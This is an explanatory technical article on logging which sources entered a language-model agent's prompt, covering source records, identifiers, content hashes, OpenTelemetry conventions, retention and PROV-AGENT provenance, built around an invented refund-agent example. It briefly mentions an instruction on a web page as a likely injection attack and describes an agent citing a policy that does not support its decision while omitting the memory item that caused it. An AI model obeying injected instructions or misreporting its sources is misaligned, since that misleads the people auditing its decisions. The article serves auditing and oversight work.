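# Recording which sources entered a language-model agent's prompt, in logs and in memory

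## What goes into an agent's prompt and what a source record contains

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task in several steps, and that can call tools such as a search engine, a database or a code interpreter. At each step the model receives a block of text, the prompt, and produces more text. The prompt combines the developer's instructions, the user's messages, documents, web pages, the results of tool calls, and notes that the agent stored in earlier sessions. Each of these is a *source*, meaning anything whose content can enter the prompt. A *source record* is the log entry that lists the sources in one prompt, with their identifiers, versions and times.

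Without a record of which sources entered an agent's prompt, it can be impossible to find out why the agent made a mistake. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026), a specification for document stores that agents read from, gives a hypothetical example in which a procurement agent approves a vendor under a company's risk policy. Six months later an auditor objects, because the company had changed the risk threshold a year before the approval. The search index held both the old and new policies, and the agent received the old one, which was on the right topic but out of date. No log shows which version the agent received, so the auditor cannot establish what went wrong.

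### How the program builds the prompt

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, published by OpenAI, Bolin (2026) describes how the company's coding agent, Codex CLI, assembles its prompt. The prompt is a list of items, most of which come from the program that runs the agent, often called the harness. Each item in the initial prompt has a role that determines how much weight it should carry. From most to least weight, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. Before adding the user's message, the harness adds general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a message about file permissions and network access, any extra instructions from the developer or the user's configuration files, and the current working directory.

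The model then produces either a final message or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the request and the output to the list, and sends the whole list back. A single turn of conversation can contain hundreds of these rounds. The model's side keeps nothing between rounds, so the client program reassembles the context from scratch on every call (Mason, 2026, *The Missing Memory Hierarchy*).

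This is why the program should keep the record. Just before each call, it holds the prompt as a list of separate items and can identify the source of each one. The model receives the text as a single sequence of tokens. If someone asks the model afterwards which documents it had, it generates an answer that may be wrong.

The harness does not always determine the final prompt. In the set-up that Bolin describes, OpenAI's server supplies the content of the system message and decides the order of the first three items, so a log on the user's machine cannot cover the whole prompt. Mason's system, Pichay, sits between the client and the model and replaces old tool results with short markers without notifying the client. In one live deployment it cut the context from 5,038 KB to 339 KB, so a log taken in the client would have listed about fifteen times as much text as the model received. The safest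 place to make the record is the last point that the operator controls before the text is sent to the model.

Harnesses also shorten text before it reaches the model. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) tests a coding agent that keeps the complete conversation in the program's memory but gives the model only a "working view" of it. New tool results enter the view in full, and fixed rules shorten older ones in stages as space runs out. The same search result can be complete at one step and cut to a fragment thirty steps later, so each model call needs its own source record, rather than one for the whole conversation. When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces the list with a smaller one that includes an encrypted item. The harness can log that this item was present but cannot read it.

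A log of the query alone can't reliably show which documents a search returned, because running the search again may return different ones. Sulpovar and colleagues tested this with 50 queries over a synthetic collection of 1,060 documents. Keyword search returned the same documents every time. A typical vector index, which finds passages by approximate similarity of meaning, returned different documents on repeats of the same query for 80% of the queries. The average overlap between result sets (documents in common, divided by all documents in either set) was 0.611, and the lowest was 0.210. The exact figures may not carry over to other settings, because the collection was artificial and the first author's company develops ContextNest. But the cause of the variation is well understood, since the results of an approximate index depend on its settings and on the order in which documents were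 added.

### A refund and its source record

In an invented example, an online shop has a customer-service agent. On 20 May 2026 a customer asks it for a full refund on a pair of headphones. The agent makes four model calls. The first call's prompt holds three sources: version 14 of the system prompt (the shop's standing instructions to the agent), stored memory item m-318, and the customer's message. The model then requests an order lookup, a search of the shop's policies and a page from the headphone maker's website, one after another. By the fourth call the prompt holds six sources, and the agent approves the refund.

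The order lookup gives a delivery date of 9 April, 41 days earlier. The refund policy, at revision 7, allows full refunds within 30 days of delivery and store credit after that, so the refund was a mistake. The web page explains how to reset the headphones. Memory item m-318 reads: "Buys often. Was upset about a slow refund in January." The shop wants to know how the mistake happened.

Here is the source record for the fourth call, with the hashes cut to four characters.

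| Position | Identifier | Type | Version | Content hash | Time retrieved | Portion included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refund-agent prompt | instruction | 14 | a91c | 10:02:11 | all |
| 2 | m-318 | memory item | 1 | 5be0 | 10:02:11 | all |
| 3 | message 20417 | user message | none | c27d | 10:02:11 | all |
| 4 | lookup call 77 | tool result | none | 08f3 | 10:02:14 | 6 of 31 fields |
| 5 | refund policy | document | revision 7 | e64a | 10:02:17 | section 3 of 9 |
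| 6 | the page's web address | web page | none | 71b9 | 10:02:21 | first 2,000 of 9,400 characters |

(A real record would also list the tool definitions and the model's own earlier requests, since those are in the prompt too.)

The *identifier* is a short value that always refers to the same source. The *version* distinguishes successive states of that source, if anyone tracks them. The order lookup has no version, so the record relies on the *time retrieved*, which is less precise because a delivery status can change a minute later. If the lookup came from a cache, the data may also be older than the time retrieved suggests. For live data, ContextNest's audit entries therefore include whether the result came from a cache, along with the tools called and the server used.

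The *content hash* is a fixed-length value that a program computes from a text, and in practice it changes whenever the text changes. In this table it covers the text exactly as it entered the prompt. An auditor who later finds a copy of revision 7 can extract section 3, compute its hash and compare it with the recorded one. The comparison works only if the data is written the same way both times. Two order lookups that contain the same facts but list the fields in a different sequence have different hashes, so ContextNest converts structured data to a standard form before hashing, which fixes the field sequence, number format and spacing.

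The *type* field distinguishes instructions from other content. "Always approve refunds" is the shop's rule when it appears in the system prompt, but probably an attack when it appears on a web page. The *position* field helps when two sources disagree, or when someone suspects that the model overlooked a relevant source in a long prompt.

The *portion included* is easy to leave out of a record, and without it a reviewer can judge the model unfairly. Suppose section 6 of the policy has a special rule for faulty goods. A reviewer who sees only "refund policy, revision 7" might blame the model for ignoring that rule, when the rule was never in the prompt. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026) makes a related point about a system that moves old context into an archive and leaves a short handle with a path, a size and a checksum. The archive holds a faithful copy of what the model received,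 so if a tool had already cut off half the document, that half is missing from the archive too.

Whether the log should hold the full text next to these fields is a separate choice, with consequences for storage and privacy.

### What each identifier still names later

An identifier is most useful months after it is recorded, when people have edited, moved or deleted the source it names. The four common kinds of identifier fail in different ways.

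| Kind | Example | After an edit | After a move | After a deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned number | m-318 | The same item, with whatever text it has now | The same item, if someone updates the register | An item that no longer exists |
| Version number | revision 7 of the refund policy | The old text, if the store keeps old revisions | The same revision, if the policy's name still leads anywhere | Which revision it was, without the text |
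| Web address | the headphone maker's page | Whatever the page contains now | Nothing, or a different page | Nothing |
| Content hash | e64a, for section 3 | The old text only | The same text, wherever a copy turns up | The old text, as a check on any surviving copy |

Web addresses are the weakest of these. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) reviews earlier studies of links in scholarly writing. A 2014 study found that a fifth of the links no longer worked, and a 2016 study found that more than 75% of references led to pages whose content had changed since the author cited them. Changed pages are worse for an auditor than dead links because they are harder to notice.

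An assigned number depends on a register that connects it to the thing it identifies. Di Cosmo (2021), in *The SWHID intrinsic identifier for software*, points out that even a DOI, the standard identifier for academic papers, can come to lead somewhere else, and that a user can't detect this from outside. A content hash needs no register because anyone can compute it directly from the object. *Terms and definitions*, part of the SWHID standard for naming software, calls such identifiers "intrinsic". Software Heritage's *Intrinsic and Extrinsic identifiers* stresses that anyone can therefore check that an object matches its identifier without trusting whoever keeps the archive.

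A source record should keep its other fields alongside the hash. *Referencing Source Code Artifacts* (2020) notes that an intrinsic identifier, such as a hash, can only name a digital object, not a person or an institution. By the same logic, it cannot name "our refund policy" as a thing that stays the same through many revisions. The shop needs that name to find which other refunds went through under the same policy, and it needs the hash to show which words the model received.

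In the headphones example, the shop publishes revision 8 in June, which extends the refund period to 45 days. An auditor who opens the policy in August finds that it allows a refund after 41 days, and closes the case. If the record says "revision 7", the auditor can still see the mistake. ContextNest has floating addresses, which lead to the latest published version, and pinned addresses, which lead to the version in force at a numbered snapshot of the whole store. Mason's markers for removed files are floating. They contain a file path, and a model that follows one gets the current file. Mason counts this as an advantage, and it surely is for a programmer halfway through a job, but it doesn't help anyone find out what the model had read before. Pichay does keep a hash next to each path, and uses it to tell whether someone has since edited the file.

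Some sources have no lasting identity. Mason puts the output of shell commands and searches in this group, and the shop's order lookup is similar. A hash of such a result can only verify a saved copy, and there may not be one. ContextNest can hold copies of live results in a staging area, by default for 30 days. According to the ContextNest paper, this lets an auditor reconstruct the evidence after six months, but by then the copy would have been deleted under the default setting unless somebody had marked it for keeping or turned it into a permanent document.

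### Presence, influence and support

The source record settles that m-318 was in the prompt. It does not settle whether m-318 had anything to do with the refund. Three relations between a source and an outcome are easy to run together here:

- *Presence*: the source was in the prompt.
- *Influence*: the output would have been different without the source.
- *Support*: the content of the source justifies the claim or action.

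*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, gives operational tests for such relations. An item is present if the harness supplied it to the step. Influence is counterfactual, meaning that without the item the step would not have happened or would have gone differently. To test support, a third party reads both contents and judges whether the first, if true, gives enough reason for the second. The judges have to set the threshold for "enough" in advance. If the second is an action, they judge whether the first supports the action's precondition, the proposition that has to hold for the action to be right.

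In the refund case, the web page was only present in the prompt. Suppose the shop's engineers delete it, rerun the fourth call several times, and get the same refund. Then they delete m-318 instead, and the agent offers store credit. So m-318 influenced the decision, although real tests of influence need more care than this. The order lookup supports the sentence "Your headphones arrived on 9 April" in the agent's reply.

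Memory item m-318 caused the refund but does not justify it. The precondition is that the customer is entitled to a full refund under the shop's rules, and even if she buys often and was upset in January, she is still eleven days late. Wang and colleagues say annotators tend to disagree on cases like this, and advise recording the causal link and leaving out the support link unless the content warrants it. A generous shop manager might object that loyalty is a good reason for a refund. The manager would be applying a lower threshold for support, and two reviewers with no agreed standard can label the same log differently for the same reason.

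A source can also support a claim without influencing it, or even being in the prompt. If section 6 of the policy allowed refunds for this model of headphones, it would justify the decision even though the agent never received that section.

Descriptions of logging systems often claim more than that a source was present in the prompt. Sulpovar and colleagues define traceability as having records of exactly the context that "informed" an output, but their log records which documents the agent obtained. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a runtime for agents, is more careful. The runtime keeps a separate list of what went into the context, and the paper claims only that the runtime's links reflect the structure of the recorded steps, not that they show what caused the model's output.

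### Instrumented, inferred and declared links

Wang and colleagues also sort links by how they came into the log. An *instrumented* link is one that the program writes down as it runs, such as "the harness gave document 5 to call 4". An *inferred* link comes from a later judgment, by a person, by another model or by an experiment like the one with m-318. A *declared* link is the agent's own statement, such as a citation in its answer. (A fourth label, *derived*, marks links that software computes from the other links.)

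A program can always log presence directly. Influence nearly always has to be inferred, except when the program itself starts a step in response to an event, such as a retry after an error, and can log that cause. Support can never be logged directly, because it depends on what the texts mean. Even a log of every token doesn't show what the agent would have done under different conditions. In their survey, Wang and colleagues therefore prefer to keep the log at the level of steps and spend the money on the ability to replay runs and on a proper procedure for judging support.

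Wang and colleagues rank declared links as the weakest. Suppose the agent wrote to the customer: "In line with our refund policy, we have approved a full refund." This cites the refund policy, which does not support the refund, and omits m-318, the item that decided the outcome. Both errors are possible because the model generates the citation as it generates the rest of the reply, and nothing ties the citation to the computation that produced the decision. Wang and colleagues apply the same caution to a model's written reasoning, which is also an output and may leave out a source that affected the decision.

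An agent's citations are still useful because they take almost no extra work to produce and show a reviewer where to look first. But if a log stores them in the same form as links recorded by instrumentation, nobody can later count how often the agent cites sources that don't support what it wrote.

One weakness of an instrumented link is that whoever holds the log may be able to change it. Wang and colleagues compared tracing systems and found no reports that any of them protected against later tampering. ContextNest offers some protection because each entry's hash also covers the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks every later hash in the chain.

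### How a memory item gets into the prompt

The model keeps nothing between calls, so an agent needs a store outside the model to remember a customer from one month to the next. Agent memory is that store, together with the rules for writing to it and reading from it. Its contents vary a good deal between systems. Among those that Wang and colleagues review, Generative Agents saves observations for later planning, and Reflexion saves comments on its own failures.

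Item m-318 dates from January, when the same customer complained in a chat about a slow refund. At the end of that session, the model received the chat and an order history and wrote the two short sentences. The program saved them under the next free number. On 20 May, the program searched the store for items about this customer, found m-318 and put it into the prompt ahead of her message. Unless the program added a label, nothing in the prompt distinguished the item from a fact that someone had checked.

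Both the write to memory and the later retrieval therefore need a record. For the write, Wang and colleagues list the source, the time, the writer, the evidence behind the item, a confidence level and any policy that applied. For the retrieval, they list the query, the items returned, their ranking scores and the step that used them. Some products already store much of the first list. SurrealDB's *Provenance and traceability*, the documentation of a commercial memory system, describes source fields on every stored fact. These include the kind of source, a reference to the original message or document, the session and time, a trust level, the items from which the system derived the fact, and the start and end character positions of the relevant passage. Software can use those positions to jump to the exact quotation without querying the model for its source.

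The shop's source record for 20 May goes back only as far as m-318. To trace m-318 to the January chat, the shop needs a link that the program must have saved in January. Such links are easily lost once a model starts to rewrite and merge its notes.

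## OpenTelemetry: logging identifiers and storing the text elsewhere

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives programs a common format for reporting what they do. Operators mostly use these reports to find out why a system is slow or failing. In May 2026, the project reached the highest maturity level of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts shared infrastructure software (Datadog, 2026). OpenTelemetry calls the log of one agent run a *trace*. A trace consists of *spans*, one for each step, such as a model call or a search. Each span has a start time, an end time and a set of named fields.

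Programs need to use the same field names. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, gives an example in which different programs log the same model name as `model`, `llm_model_name` and `openai.request.model`, so no single dashboard can combine them. OpenTelemetry's *semantic conventions* define standard field names and their meanings. A working group started on conventions for generative AI in April 2024, according to *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), an article by the database vendor Greptime.

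Suppose the online shop from the headphones example turns on OpenTelemetry with its default settings. The trace for 20 May has one span for the whole run, four for the model calls, and one each for the memory search, the order lookup, the policy search and the web page. The span for the fourth model call records the model's name, the number of input and output tokens, and the reason the model stopped. The shop can tell from this span that the call was quick and ended normally, but not that the prompt contained m-318 or the refund policy.

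That default makes sense for the problem most operators have. OpenTelemetry's own introduction, *Inside the LLM Call*, starts with an agent that took 45 seconds to answer a simple question. The delay could have come from the model, a slow tool or repeated attempts. Timings and token counts can show which, but an auditor investigating a wrong refund needs the sources that entered the prompt.

### Three ways to handle the prompt text

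OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, as it stood in April 2026, offers developers three patterns:

1. Record none of the instructions, inputs or outputs. This is the default.
2. Record them in fields on the span. OpenTelemetry suggests this where the volume is manageable and the log storage meets any privacy rules that apply, for example while a system is still in testing.
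3. Store them elsewhere and put a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this in production where volume is a concern or the data is sensitive.

The second pattern is the simplest way to get the text, but a long prompt can exceed a logging system's size limit for one field. Greptime also points out that anyone with access to the traces can then read the customers' messages. A variant puts the text in a separate log event, which the operator can store under different rules from the trace, though not every programming language supports this yet.

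For the third pattern, OpenTelemetry describes a *hook*, a function that the operator writes and the logging library runs at each model call. The library passes it the instructions, the input messages, the output and the span. The hook can remove details such as card numbers or home addresses before it uploads the text and writes a reference to it on the span. If the operator has also turned on the second pattern, the library records the text with any changes the hook made.

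The library should run the hook even for traces it will discard. Busy systems often keep only a sample of their traces, say one in ten. That is enough to measure speed, but the shop would have only a 10% chance of keeping the trace of any particular refund. The hook still saves the text from a discarded trace, but no span is left to point to it. The shop could either exempt source records from sampling or have the hook save the source record next to the text.

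As of April 2026, OpenTelemetry had not settled how a trace should refer to text stored elsewhere. Its advice on external storage ended with a to-do note about documenting a common approach. Without one, each organisation has to invent its own field, and a tool built for one organisation's traces cannot follow the references in another's.

Some software departs from the default. Once a developer registers an OpenTelemetry integration, Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, records the inputs and outputs of every supported call unless the developer sets `recordInputs` and `recordOutputs` to false, according to AI SDK's *Telemetry*. The toolkit leaves out some data, including certain passwords and any application data (such as user numbers) that the developer has not listed, but it still records the customer's message. In the C# version of Microsoft's Agent Framework, by contrast,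 developers turn on the recording of sensitive data with a setting in their code. An operator who wants to know what is in the logs should probably check a few real spans.

### Where each source appears in a trace

The six sources in the fourth call's prompt belong to four types of span, and OpenTelemetry's defaults leave out most of what an auditor would want.

| Source | Type of span | Logged by default | Logged if turned on |
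|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, version 14 | Model call | Nothing | Full text |
| Memory item m-318 | Memory search | The type of operation | Search query and memory text |
| Customer's message | Model call | Conversation identifier, if there is one | Full text |
| Order lookup | Tool call | Tool name and call identifier | Arguments and result |
| Refund policy | Retrieval | Identifier of the document store | Search query; identifier and score of each document |
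| Web page | Tool call | Tool name and call identifier | Arguments, including the address, and result |

The retrieval span comes closest to a source record. Its optional document list has an identifier and a relevance score for each result, such as `doc_123` and 0.95 in OpenTelemetry's example. If the operator omits the list, the span identifies only the store that the agent searched, which in the shop's case might hold hundreds of policies.

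Even with the list turned on, the shop couldn't tell revision 7 of the refund policy from revision 8. OpenTelemetry asks for "at least" an identifier and a score, so the shop could add a version, a content hash and the portion included. The shop's own auditors could use these extra fields, though other companies' tools wouldn't be able to interpret them.

The document list also doesn't show which documents entered the prompt, because the harness may pass on only some of what the search returned. Suppose the policy search returns the refund policy, the delivery policy and the gift-card terms, and the harness puts only the first into the prompt. The retrieval span still lists all three. In the April 2026 text, the span for the model call had optional fields for the complete messages but no field for a list of source identifiers, so the shop still has to log which documents are in the prompt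 itself, at the model call.

The shop can use the agent's version field to record which system prompt was in use. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines this field for the agent as a whole, not specifically for its prompt, and gives examples such as "1.0.0" and "2025-05-01". If the shop changes the version whenever someone edits the prompt, it can use the version in a trace to find the right text.

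The conventions now also cover memory. Latitude, a monitoring service that accepts these spans, lists operations to create, update, delete and search memory records, and an "upsert", which updates a record or creates it if it doesn't exist. Deleting without a record identifier wipes the whole store, so an auditor looking for when m-318 was deleted should also check for deletions that give no identifier.

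Latitude asks programs to send the complete updated record with each write. If a program sends only the changed part, the service treats the rest as deleted. Programs send the text only if the operator turns on content capture. With capture on, the shop would have the January wording of m-318 even if the agent had rewritten the item since. The write is also a span in the trace of the January session, so the shop can follow it back to the chat in which the agent created the item, for as long as it keeps that trace.

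### Still in development

These conventions appear to be still in development, although one report calls them stable. In June 2026 the project moved them from its general collection to a separate repository, as Datadog (2026) noted in its newsletter for that month, and the old web page now has only OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, written for the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the new repository marks the conventions as "Development" and had no official release as of 21 August. AI SDK's documentation still called them development conventions in November 2026. Shah (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, wrote on 22 June that the working group had made them stable that month, which seems mistaken. Shah's summary also features a field, `gen_ai.system`, that the project had replaced several versions earlier.

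Names still seem to be changing. In May, Greptime called the metric for how long a model call takes `gen_ai.client.operation.duration`, while AI SDK's documentation in November lists it as `gen_ai.client.inference.duration`. OpenTelemetry also tells existing libraries to keep their old names until the operator opts in to the new ones, so two libraries in one agent can log the same fact under different names. An organisation that wants to search its traces in three years should save the version of the conventions with them.

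None of this is a reason to delay adopting the conventions. In May, OpenTelemetry's data collector gained a component that converts the field names of two other popular vocabularies into OpenTelemetry's, according to Datadog. Greptime, which sells storage for this data and so has an interest in adoption, considers the core concepts settled and calls building on the conventions a "reasonable bet".

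### The case for logging only identifiers

The usual first argument for logging identifiers is that they take up less space than the text. The numbers in this example for the shop are invented but plausible. The agent handles 10,000 conversations a day, each with four model calls. The system prompt and tool definitions take up 12,000 characters, the memory item and the customer's message together 500, the order lookup 500, the policy section 3,000 and the web page 2,000. Each character takes one byte. The harness resends everything at each call and adds the next item, so the four prompts have 12,500, 13,000, 16,000 and 18,000 characters, or 59,500 in total.

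The source records for the four calls list three, four, five and six sources, for a total of 18 rows, or 3,600 bytes at 200 bytes a row. As a middle option, the shop can save each distinct text once, under its content hash. The system prompt, the policy and the web page are the same in thousands of conversations, so only about 1,000 characters in each conversation are new.

| What the shop stores | Per conversation | Per day | Per year |
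|---|---|---|---|
| The full prompt of every call | 59.5 KB | 595 MB | 217 GB |
| Source records only | 3.6 KB | 36 MB | 13 GB |
| Source records, and each distinct text once | 4.6 KB | 46 MB | 17 GB |

Logging full prompts takes about 16 times as much space as logging source records, though the 217 GB still fits on a laptop. Logging identifiers and storing the text elsewhere also keeps all the text, and takes only 4 GB a year more than the source records alone.

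The problem is more serious for coding agents, which can make hundreds of calls in one turn. If the first prompt has *s* characters and each later prompt is *g* characters longer than the one before, the full prompts for *n* calls total *ns* + *gn*(*n* − 1)/2 characters, which grows with the square of the number of calls. With *s* = 40,000, *g* = 2,000 and *n* = 300, the prompts for a single turn take up about 102 MB, although they contain only 638,000 characters (0.64 MB) of distinct text.

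The source records have the same problem, though it is less obvious. If each call adds one source, the 300 records contain 45,150 rows in total and take up 9 MB, about 14 times the size of the text they describe. Each call still needs its own record, but the program can write it as a change from the previous one ("the same as call 211, plus this search result").

So size is a good argument against copying the whole prompt into every span. It is a poor argument for throwing the text away.

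Privacy is a better reason to store the text separately and keep only identifiers in the traces. Dozens of people may have access to the traces to fix slow or broken systems, but few of them need to read what a customer wrote about a medical problem. Separate storage lets the shop give every engineer access to the traces while limiting the text to a few investigators. The shop can also delete the text earlier than the traces, subject to any legal duty to keep or erase records.

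But identifiers can reveal private information too. Latitude suggests using a file path as the identifier of a memory record where the store has one, and a path such as `customers/jane-smith/complaints` names a customer and suggests that she complained. Web addresses can contain search terms or access codes, so AI SDK shortens the model provider's address to the server name. The shop can't shorten the address of the headphone maker's page that far, because then nobody could tell which page the agent had read, but it can remove access codes. For memory items, a meaningless identifier such as m-318 is better than a descriptive path.

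Identifiers also let the shop search by source. Suppose it discovers in July that revision 7 of the refund policy had a typo in the section on faulty goods. With source records, one query finds every call whose prompt contained that revision. With full text alone, someone has to search for the wording, and the search misses prompts where the harness had cut the sentence short or changed the formatting. The identifier query also returns prompts that contained only other sections of the policy, unless the records also include which sections were in the prompt.

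### The case for keeping the full text

An identifier is useful only as long as it leads to the right text, and often it doesn't. The studies of scholarly links mentioned earlier found that many links no longer worked or led to changed pages, though some of those citations were many years old. A shop that checks a page after six months would presumably find fewer changes. A changed page may still contain the relevant passage, but an auditor who has only the address can't tell whether it does.

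The shop's own data changes too. The courier may have updated the delivery status, the agent may have rewritten m-318, or the customer may have asked the shop to delete that item. For sources like these, a copy made at the time is often the only evidence of what the model received.

A source's identifier doesn't show how the harness cut and arranged the text. Suppose the harness shortened section 3 of the refund policy to 400 characters, and the cut came just before the sentence "After 30 days we offer store credit." The agent would have read a rule that allows refunds and nothing about what happens later. The log entry would still be "refund policy, revision 7, section 3", the same as if the agent had read the whole section. Programmers can log the start and end positions of the cut if they think of it in advance, but harnesses transform text in many other ways. They convert web pages to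 plain text, drop table columns, and put labels or separators around each source. If m-318 stood directly under the shop's instructions with no label, the model might have taken it as one of them. An investigator could see that the label was missing by reading the exact prompt, but probably not from any other record.

Tests of influence also require the exact prompt. When the shop's engineers rerun the fourth call without m-318, the rest of the prompt must be unchanged. If they rebuild the prompt from the current policy and order data, a different answer could come from changes in that data or policy rather than from removing m-318.

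Greptime calls prompts and outputs both the most valuable debugging data and the most sensitive. TrueFoundry's Wang accepts that full text is useful evidence but says that keeping it is not always appropriate or necessary. The argument for keeping the text, at least for some months, is stronger for an agent that pays out money than for one that recommends films, where identifiers may well be enough.

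### Keeping both, for different lengths of time

The two cases are compatible, because the log and the text can be stored separately and kept for different lengths of time. In a combined design, the shop's log holds the source record for each model call, along with the harness version, the model settings, and a hash of the complete prompt as the program sent it. A separate text store holds each distinct text once, under its content hash. The shop might keep the log for two years and the customers' texts for 60 days.

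Greptime describes the reference on the span as the URL of the stored text. The span should also record a hash of the text, since the text at a URL can change. If the store also uses that hash as the text's key, an investigator can check retrieved text by hashing it and comparing the result with the key.

To reconstruct the fourth prompt, an investigator goes through these steps:

1. Read the source record for the call.
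2. Fetch each text from the text store by its hash, or from its original home by its version.
3. If the text came from its original home, cut it to the portion in the record.
4. Run the recorded version of the harness to put the pieces in order and add its labels and separators.
5. Hash the result and compare it with the prompt hash in the log.

If the two hashes match, the investigator has the exact prompt. If they don't, the hashes of the individual sources help narrow down where the prompts differ. If all six source hashes match, the difference must be in the parts the harness added or in something the record left out.

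Running the exact prompt again may not give the same answer, because models usually pick their words partly at random. Some providers accept a seed, a number meant to control this randomness, but according to OpenTelemetry it only makes the same result "more likely". The engineers should therefore run the call several times.

Suppose the auditor arrives in August, after the 60 days. The text store no longer has the customer's message, the order lookup or the web page. But the policy store still has revision 7, the shop's code repository has version 14 of the system prompt, and the order database still gives 9 April as the delivery date. The auditor can extract the six fields, write them in the standard form and compare the hash. If it matches, the agent received that date, and the auditor has shown the mistake without a saved copy. But if the customer has since returned the headphones and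 one of the six fields is the order status, the hash won't match, and the auditor can no longer prove what the agent received.

The shop can reduce such losses by setting a separate retention period for each type of source. Policies and system prompts contain no personal data and take up little space, so the shop can keep them indefinitely. It can also put a hold on the texts of any run that a customer disputes. Several runs may share a stored text, so the program has to check that no other run still needs a text before deleting it.

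### Guessing the text behind a hash

Deleting a customer's text while keeping its hash doesn't always remove the information. Anyone with the hash can test guesses at the text by hashing them and looking for a match. This is practical when the text is short or predictable, because there are few guesses to try, but not when it is long and unpredictable.

Anyone who can check a hash can also use it to test guesses about the original text. In the order lookup, an employee who can read the log and knows everything about the order except the delivery date needs at most 365 guesses to cover a year. If a tool result consists only of a ten-digit phone number, there are ten billion possibilities. A single graphics card can make a billion guesses a second, so it can try them all in ten seconds.

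A hash of the complete prompt is no safer, despite the prompt's length, if the employee knows everything in it except the customer's message. The system prompt and the policy are available inside the company, and the log lists their versions. If the message is a common reply such as "Yes please", the employee can assemble the prompt with each of a few thousand common replies, hash each version and compare the results with the logged hash.

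The standard remedy is a keyed hash, such as HMAC, which mixes a secret key into the computation so nobody without the key can test a guess. Equal texts still have equal hashes under the same key, so the shop can still find every run that used a given text. But an outside auditor needs the key or has to trust the shop to do the check.

Another option is to add a different random value, a *salt*, to each text before hashing. If the shop keeps the salt next to the hash, the employee can include it in each guess. If the shop keeps the salt with the text and deletes both together, the employee can't use the remaining hash to test guesses, but the shop can't use it to check a copy that turns up later either. Salts also give equal texts different hashes, so the shop would have to store a repeated text again each time it appears.

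The shop can use plain hashes for the refund policy and the web page, since anyone can read those texts and plain hashes let an outsider check a copy. It should use keyed hashes for the customer's message, the order lookup, the memory item and the complete prompt, and store the key where the people who read the logs can't access it.

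## PROV-AGENT: tracing an error through a scientific workflow

A source record lists what went into one model call. Many of those sources are the output of earlier steps, so an investigator who finds a bad source still has to find out what produced it. Scientists had this problem long before language models, because one published result can depend on a chain of instrument readings, scripts and simulations. They call the history of a result its *provenance*. PROV-AGENT, a system from Oak Ridge and Argonne National Laboratories in the US, records the provenance of workflows in which some steps are model calls.

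### The W3C PROV model

PROV-AGENT extends W3C PROV, a general vocabulary for provenance that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013. In PROV, an *entity* is a thing with a history, usually a piece of data such as a document or a sensor reading. An *activity* is something that happens over time, such as a simulation run. An *agent* is responsible for an activity and can be a person, an organisation or software, so the term is broader than "language-model agent".

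The three main relations are that an activity *used* an entity, an entity *was generated by* an activity, and an entity *was derived from* another entity. Each relation points from a result to what came before it.

Memory item m-318 from the headphones example shows why PROV needs both *used* and *derived*. In January, the summarising step used the customer's chat, an order history and the shop's instructions, and generated m-318. "Buys often" comes from the order history, and "Was upset about a slow refund in January" comes from the chat, so the item was derived from both. It was not derived from the instructions, although the step used them. A program can log *used* and *generated* automatically, because it passes each step its inputs and collects the outputs. Derivation is harder to log because it depends on what the step did with the content.

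### What PROV-AGENT adds

Many agent frameworks record prompts and responses, but *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) points out that these records are usually not connected to the rest of the workflow. A laboratory could read the prompt behind a bad decision but not see which simulation produced the numbers in the prompt, or which later steps relied on the decision. PROV-AGENT puts these records and the rest of the workflow in one graph by defining narrower types of PROV's entities, activities and agents.

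| PROV term | In an ordinary workflow | Added for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Scientific data; where a task ran; how much processor time it took | Prompts, responses, the model and its settings |
| Activity | A task, a workflow, a whole campaign of experiments | A tool run, a model call |
| Agent | A person or organisation | An AI agent |

A model call uses a prompt and a model, and generates a response. If a tool relied on a model call, the graph links the two with another PROV relation, *was informed by*. The graph also links the tool's output to the AI agent responsible for it.

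PROV-AGENT captures much of this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. An MCP tool has defined inputs and a return value, so a program can record both without knowing what the tool does. PROV-AGENT builds on Flowcept, an open-source provenance system. When a developer adds the line `@flowcept_agent_tool` above a tool's code, Flowcept records every run of the tool with its inputs, outputs and the agent that ran it. A wrapper around the language model records each prompt and response, along with the model's name, provider and settings. Flowcept could already collect data from ordinary workflow steps, and a central service merges all these records into one database while the workflow runs.

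This method has some gaps. In Souza and colleagues' code example, the tool builds the prompt from a set of scores it receives. If the code put only the best three scores into the prompt, the graph would still show that the tool run used all of them, and an investigator would have to read the prompt to find out which ones the model received. If the tool opened a file that wasn't among its inputs, the file's text might appear in the prompt with no link to the file. The first version also records only the agent's name and identifier. PROV-AGENT's data model has room for the version of the tool's code, which an investigator would need if someone had changed the code between two runs.

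### The 3D-printing workflow

Souza and colleagues tried the system on a workflow for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge. Sensors at the printer collect data on each layer and send it to a supercomputer at another facility. There, a physics model predicts how different control choices would affect the coming layers, and an analysis program scores each option. An AI agent sends the options and scores to GPT-4o, a cloud-hosted model, and chooses one. The agent also considers its previous decisions, so a mistake on one layer can affect every layer after it, and a print can have thousands of layers.

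The paper describes five queries that the graph can answer:

1. What is the full history of a decision, back to the first input?
2. What did the agent decide for layer 2, what were the options and scores, and what was its reasoning?
3. What were the prompt and response behind a surprising decision?
4. How did a decision affect later steps?
5. Where did wrong data come from, and where did it go?

(The "reasoning" in the second query is only the model's written response.)

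Users can ask these questions in a chat window. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025) describes a chat agent that turns a question in ordinary language into a database query. An investigator should save the generated query with the answer, because a slightly wrong query can return a believable result.

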